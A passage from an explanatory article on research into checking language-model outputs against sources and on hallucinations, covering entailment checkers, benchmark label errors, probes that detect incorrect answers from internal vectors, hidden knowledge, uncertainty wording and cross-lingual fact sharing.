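|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model from the *TRUE* project | 11 billion | 61.4% | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 68.9% | 71.7% | 57.8% |
| MiniCheck, by another team | 770 million | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |

GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did better than all the specialised checkers, and it is now several generations old. The main reason to use a small checker today is that it is cheaper. TrueTeacher's basic idea has lasted better than the model, since MiniCheck was also trained on data that a larger model produced.

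TrueTeacher scored 57.8% on search answers, although its AUC on the same pairs was 0.805. It usually ranked supported pairs above unsupported ones, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 was wrong for these pairs. A bad cut-off matters to anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer, and AUC does not reveal it. The test was also somewhat unfair to TrueTeacher, which had learned to judge whole summaries, not question-answer pairs.

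### Errors in the benchmark

These comparisons depend on the accuracy of the human labels. *TRUE* reports labelling errors in 35 of the 80 cases examined that all three leading methods got wrong, but in only 10 of 100 random cases, and concludes that a high error rate is specific to hard cases.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which Szpektor also co-wrote, took a more critical view of the *TRUE* benchmark. The team took 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE* and had four language models label them, using four differently worded prompts each. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the authors judged the example again without seeing either answer. In one mislabelled example, the source named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the text "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled "inconsistent".

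| Dataset | Type of text | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims for fact-checking | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 6.2% |

The average is about 13%, close to the 10% in the earlier random check. The new study also gave evidence that labelling errors on this scale can change the conclusions. With corrected labels, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving it from third place to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the team had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. It had probably learned to repeat some of the labelling mistakes.

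The size of GPT-4's improvement is less certain. Nahum and colleagues re-examined only the cases in which the language models disagreed with the label. Every correction therefore changed a label to the models' combined answer, so that answer's measured accuracy could only rise. Mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in place. GPT-4 was one of the four models that produced the combined answer. The two judges were also unsure about many of these cases and initially agreed on only about 76% of them. The label errors are real, but a full review would probably show a smaller gain for the language models.

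### Pictures

The same approach works when the source is an image. *What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) treated the picture as the first text and the caption as the second, and tested whether everything in the caption could be inferred from the picture. *RefVNLI* also compares a generated picture with a reference photo, and gives separate scores for how well the picture matches the description and the subject. For training, the team paired video frames of the same dog as positive examples and frames of different dogs as negative ones. They also repainted parts of some subjects to train the model to detect small changes. The model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 million examples. On one benchmark's pictures of objects, its AUC for recognising the subject was 0.857, compared with 0.794 for a method based on GPT-4o. On landmarks, which were absent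 from its training data, it scored 0.822, below the GPT-4o method's 0.899. It also has trouble when the reference photo and the generated picture differ in style.

### When the source is wrong

As in the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, even a perfect entailment checker would accept a false date copied from the source and reject the correct one. *TRUE* uses this standard because judging a text against the whole world depends on what the judge knows and believes, whereas two people can compare a summary with the same article. This makes the task manageable, but someone else has to choose the source. Roit and colleagues warn that automatic summaries can amplify misinformation when the input is untrustworthy, and rewarding entailment does not prevent this.

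The problem is more obvious when a chatbot searches the web and finds pages that contradict each other. Entailment can show which page supports a statement but not which page is right. An abstract on Szpektor's Google Research page describes a study that sorted such conflicts into types, because they arise for different reasons and need different responses. The team found that telling a language model which type of conflict the pages might contain significantly improved its answers, though they still saw a lot of room for improvement.

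## What has his joint work found about what language models know?

An entailment checker can show that an answer lacks support, but not why the model gave it. The model may never have learned the fact, in which case it needs an outside source or further training. If it did learn the fact but still answered wrongly, a different prompt or a small change to its computation may be enough.

### Lacking a fact and erring despite it

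Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked a model each question five times. They took it to know the fact if it answered correctly four or five times, to be considering several possibilities if it did so one to three times, and not to know the fact if it never did. They then put three examples with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H, before questions whose answers the model knew. This made the model get some of those questions wrong.

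The team tried to prevent these errors by steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal representations to move them closer to those that accompany correct answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so they tested it only on questions whose answers the model knew. It worked well on the attention blocks, which pass information between tokens, but steering the main stream of vectors harmed the model's general ability to predict text.

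The same team of Adi Simhi, Jonathan Herzig, Szpektor and Yonatan Belinkov soon wrote a sequel, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), which used a stricter test. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered correctly six times out of six, and as lacking it only if it answered wrongly all six times. The team left out facts with mixed results, then changed the prompts for the known questions and counted the errors in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

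Wrong examples in the prompt caused errors on 11% to 24% of the known questions, depending on the model and dataset. Even when the prompt told the models to be factual and precise, they made errors on 4% to 12%. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The instruction may not be the only cause, because this prompt also contained one worked example instead of three.

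The distinction was useful for correcting errors. The team added an instruction to answer factually despite any problems in the text. This fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but at most 3.2% of those on unknown ones. Other wordings of the instruction worked just as well.

Szpektor also co-wrote *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), which used steering to check the sorting. If the sorting is right, steering should help with facts that a model has and do little for facts that it lacks. Steering reduced errors on known facts by as much as 22%, while the improvement on unknown facts stayed below 8%. Models also sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty despite knowing the right one, at rates of 9% to 43%. Some methods for reducing hallucinations did well on average but failed disproportionately on these cases.

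### Reading correctness from the vectors

The sorting relies on what a model writes, whereas a probe relies on the model's vectors. A common kind of probe gives every number in a vector a weight. Training sets the weights so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and the probe turns the sum into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the vector, w the weights and b a constant. Each probe reads one layer at one token, so researchers usually train one for every layer and keep the one that does best on a separate set of questions.

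Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, investigated which token a probe should read to detect a model's errors. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, and used "hallucination" for any error, including faulty arithmetic and biased guesses. Earlier probes often read the last token of the response, which can be far from the word that makes the answer right or wrong. For example, a model may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and then continue. Orgad and colleagues read "Hartford", which they call the exact answer token.

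The table gives AUCs for detecting errors. The last column gives the best result among methods that use the model's output probabilities, including its probability of calling its own answer true. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

| Model and dataset | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer token | Best output-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
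| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, mathematics | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, mathematics | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Reading the exact answer helped in every case, but for Llama on trivia questions the gain was only 0.02, and the probe's lead over the output-based methods was also small.

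On TriviaQA, a probe that read the end of the question reached 0.76 for Mistral before the model had written anything. This complicates the interpretation, because the probe had no answer to evaluate. Orgad and colleagues think the vector at that point reflects whether the model is generally able to answer the question.

Probes also transferred poorly. A probe trained on one dataset usually beat guessing on another, but rarely beat the output probabilities, which need no training. Even this scoring was generous, because a probe that tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, with an AUC of 0.3, received credit for 0.7. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The team concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one, so an error detector needs testing on the kind of task where people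 will use it.

They then sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, grouped the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained a probe to recognise each pattern.

| Pattern in the 30 answers | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| One right and one wrong answer, about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
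| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Scattered guesses were easy to recognise from the vectors, while a mistake that the model made consistently was much harder.

Finally, the team had a probe choose the best of the 30 answers, which improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. For questions that Mistral mostly got wrong but sometimes got right, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The model's usual answer to these questions is wrong by definition, so there is a lot of room to improve. On TriviaQA questions that the model already mostly got right, the probe hardly helped.

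### Hidden knowledge

If a probe can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives, the model seems to know more than it expresses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a measurement. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

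The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. Here is an invented example for the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Canberra, ACT | Yes | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Perth | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. By output probability, "Canberra" ranks above "Melbourne" and "Perth", and "Canberra, ACT" ranks above only "Perth", so K is 3/6, or 0.5. By probe score, "Canberra" ranks above all three wrong answers and "Canberra, ACT" ranks above two, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The relative gap is (0.83 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 67%.

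The team claims hidden knowledge only if the probe beats all three output-based scores they tried by a statistically significant margin. These scores are the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's probability of judging the answer correct when asked. The third was the strongest throughout.

They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model mark them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average lead over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The lead is relative, so if the output-based K is 0.5, a 40% lead puts the probe's K at 0.7, and it does not mean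 that models hide 40% of their facts.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions while the output-based scores had no training for the task. The team removed overlapping facts from the training questions so that the probe could not memorise the answers, but it could still have learned what correct answers to these four kinds of question tend to look like.

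In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the team added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it first in 9% of all questions, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first.

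These missing answers limit how much a probe can improve accuracy. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the models had also produced the missing reference answers, it would have reached 32.0%.

### Truth or recall?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. The two often go together. A model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may write that she was born in Portland, and its vectors will differ from those behind a well-known fact. But Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may draw on that real association and wrongly write that he was born there. Its vectors may then look much like those for a correct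 answer.

To separate these cases, the team blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predicted words changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the team classed the error as associated with the subject. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 such errors out of 8,787.

Three kinds of probe distinguished these associated errors from correct answers with AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the remaining errors. Two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject, had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.48 on the associated errors, no better than guessing. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of responses about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

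This is a serious objection to using a probe as a general truth detector, because a high AUC on a mixed set of errors can come mostly from the errors that are easy to detect. Two results from Orgad and colleagues fit the objection. One of their probes worked before the model had answered, and their probes had trouble recognising questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer.

This result does not refute the main finding of Orgad and colleagues. Cheang and colleagues read the last token in the last layer, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the exact answer tokens, often in middle to later layers. A probe there might do better on associated errors. Even 0.69 is well above guessing, so some information about correctness remains.

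The objection has less force against *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question. A signal that shows only whether the model recalls something about the Volvo B58 would be similar for every answer, so it could not rank them. To address this problem, Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer. They paired the model's correct answer with a wrong one, so the probe had to learn which answer was right, not whether the model knew the subject. But the strength of an association can also differ between answers, as with "BMW" and "Volvo Buses". The probe overcame a misleading association in that example, but the team did not measure how often it does so.

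### Tests on newer models

More recent probes have the same problem with unfamiliar subjects. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) tested an established type of probe on biomedical questions. When the probe was trained on general questions instead of biomedical ones, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on Qwen3-14B and from 0.83 to 0.64 on Qwen3-30B.

They recovered much of the loss by removing the part of the answer's vector that points in the same direction as the question's vector, since that part varied most between subjects. The AUC on biomedical questions rose to 0.77 and 0.78, still without biomedical training. They did not report associated errors separately, so the recall objection may still apply to these models.

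Outside researchers cannot read the vectors of the largest commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models through their answers in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study Szpektor did not work on. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25% to 33%. This gap is partly due to the definitions, since success on either of two tasks was enough for encoding, while recall required mostly correct answers to all four versions of a question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out some of the knowledge that appears hidden.

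Reasoning is one way to do that. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), also written without Szpektor, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question, and reasoning consistently increased the chance that at least one was correct, even though most questions needed no intermediate steps. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one dataset was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. Recalling related facts helped further, but when the model made up such facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

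Both studies support the claim that models store facts they fail to produce in an ordinary answer. Neither used probes, so they do not show whether a probe detects truth or recall.

### Wording that matches uncertainty

People who use a chatbot have to judge its certainty from its wording. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured whether the two agree:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

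A response's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across its claims. Decisiveness is how firmly the response states a claim, as rated from 0 to 1 by another model. Confidence is the degree to which 20 further answers from the model that wrote the response support the claim. Suppose a response says that Obama is a politician, "possibly born in 1961". If both values are 1 for the first claim, and the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, the response is less firm about the year than it should be, and its faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8.

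Across 16 models and 10 datasets, the team found that models mostly did badly at this, and that asking them to express uncertainty helped only a little. MetaFaith uses a language model to write more detailed instructions for the chatbot to reflect on its confidence and put it into words. These instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges gave the resulting answers an 83% win rate over those from the simple request. The automatic ratings of decisiveness correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.67.

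The measure doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. A model that repeats the same false answer 20 times and states it firmly gets a perfect score. MetaFaith can therefore help users notice when a model is guessing, but it can't help them spot the confident errors described in *HACK*.

### Facts shared across languages

A model may also know a fact in one language and fail to give it in another. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested 7-billion-parameter models on about 35,000 facts in 13 languages. On average, four models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% across all 13. Perfect sharing of facts between languages could therefore raise the score in the best language by a little over 50%. The abstract gives an increase of up to 150%, which seems to be a mistake, since 42.5 is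 about 150% *of* 27.6. The 42.5% may also include some lucky guesses, because a model had 13 chances to get each fact right.

A model that gives the same answer in two languages may still store the fact twice. To test for this, the team edited the model's parameters so that it gave a wrong answer in one language, then asked the same question in another. For example, if changing Alan Turing's birthplace to Paris in English also changes the Russian answer, the two languages share the stored fact. If it doesn't, they probably have separate copies.

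Edits spread most between languages with the same script, such as English and French or Russian and Ukrainian. When BLOOM, a multilingual model, got a fact right in one language, it also got it right in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but edits carried over between such languages only 8.4% of the time. Spelling may explain part of this. "Paris" is spelled the same in English and French but not in Russian, so an edit that makes the model write those letters could carry over to French more easily even if the model stored the fact separately for each language.
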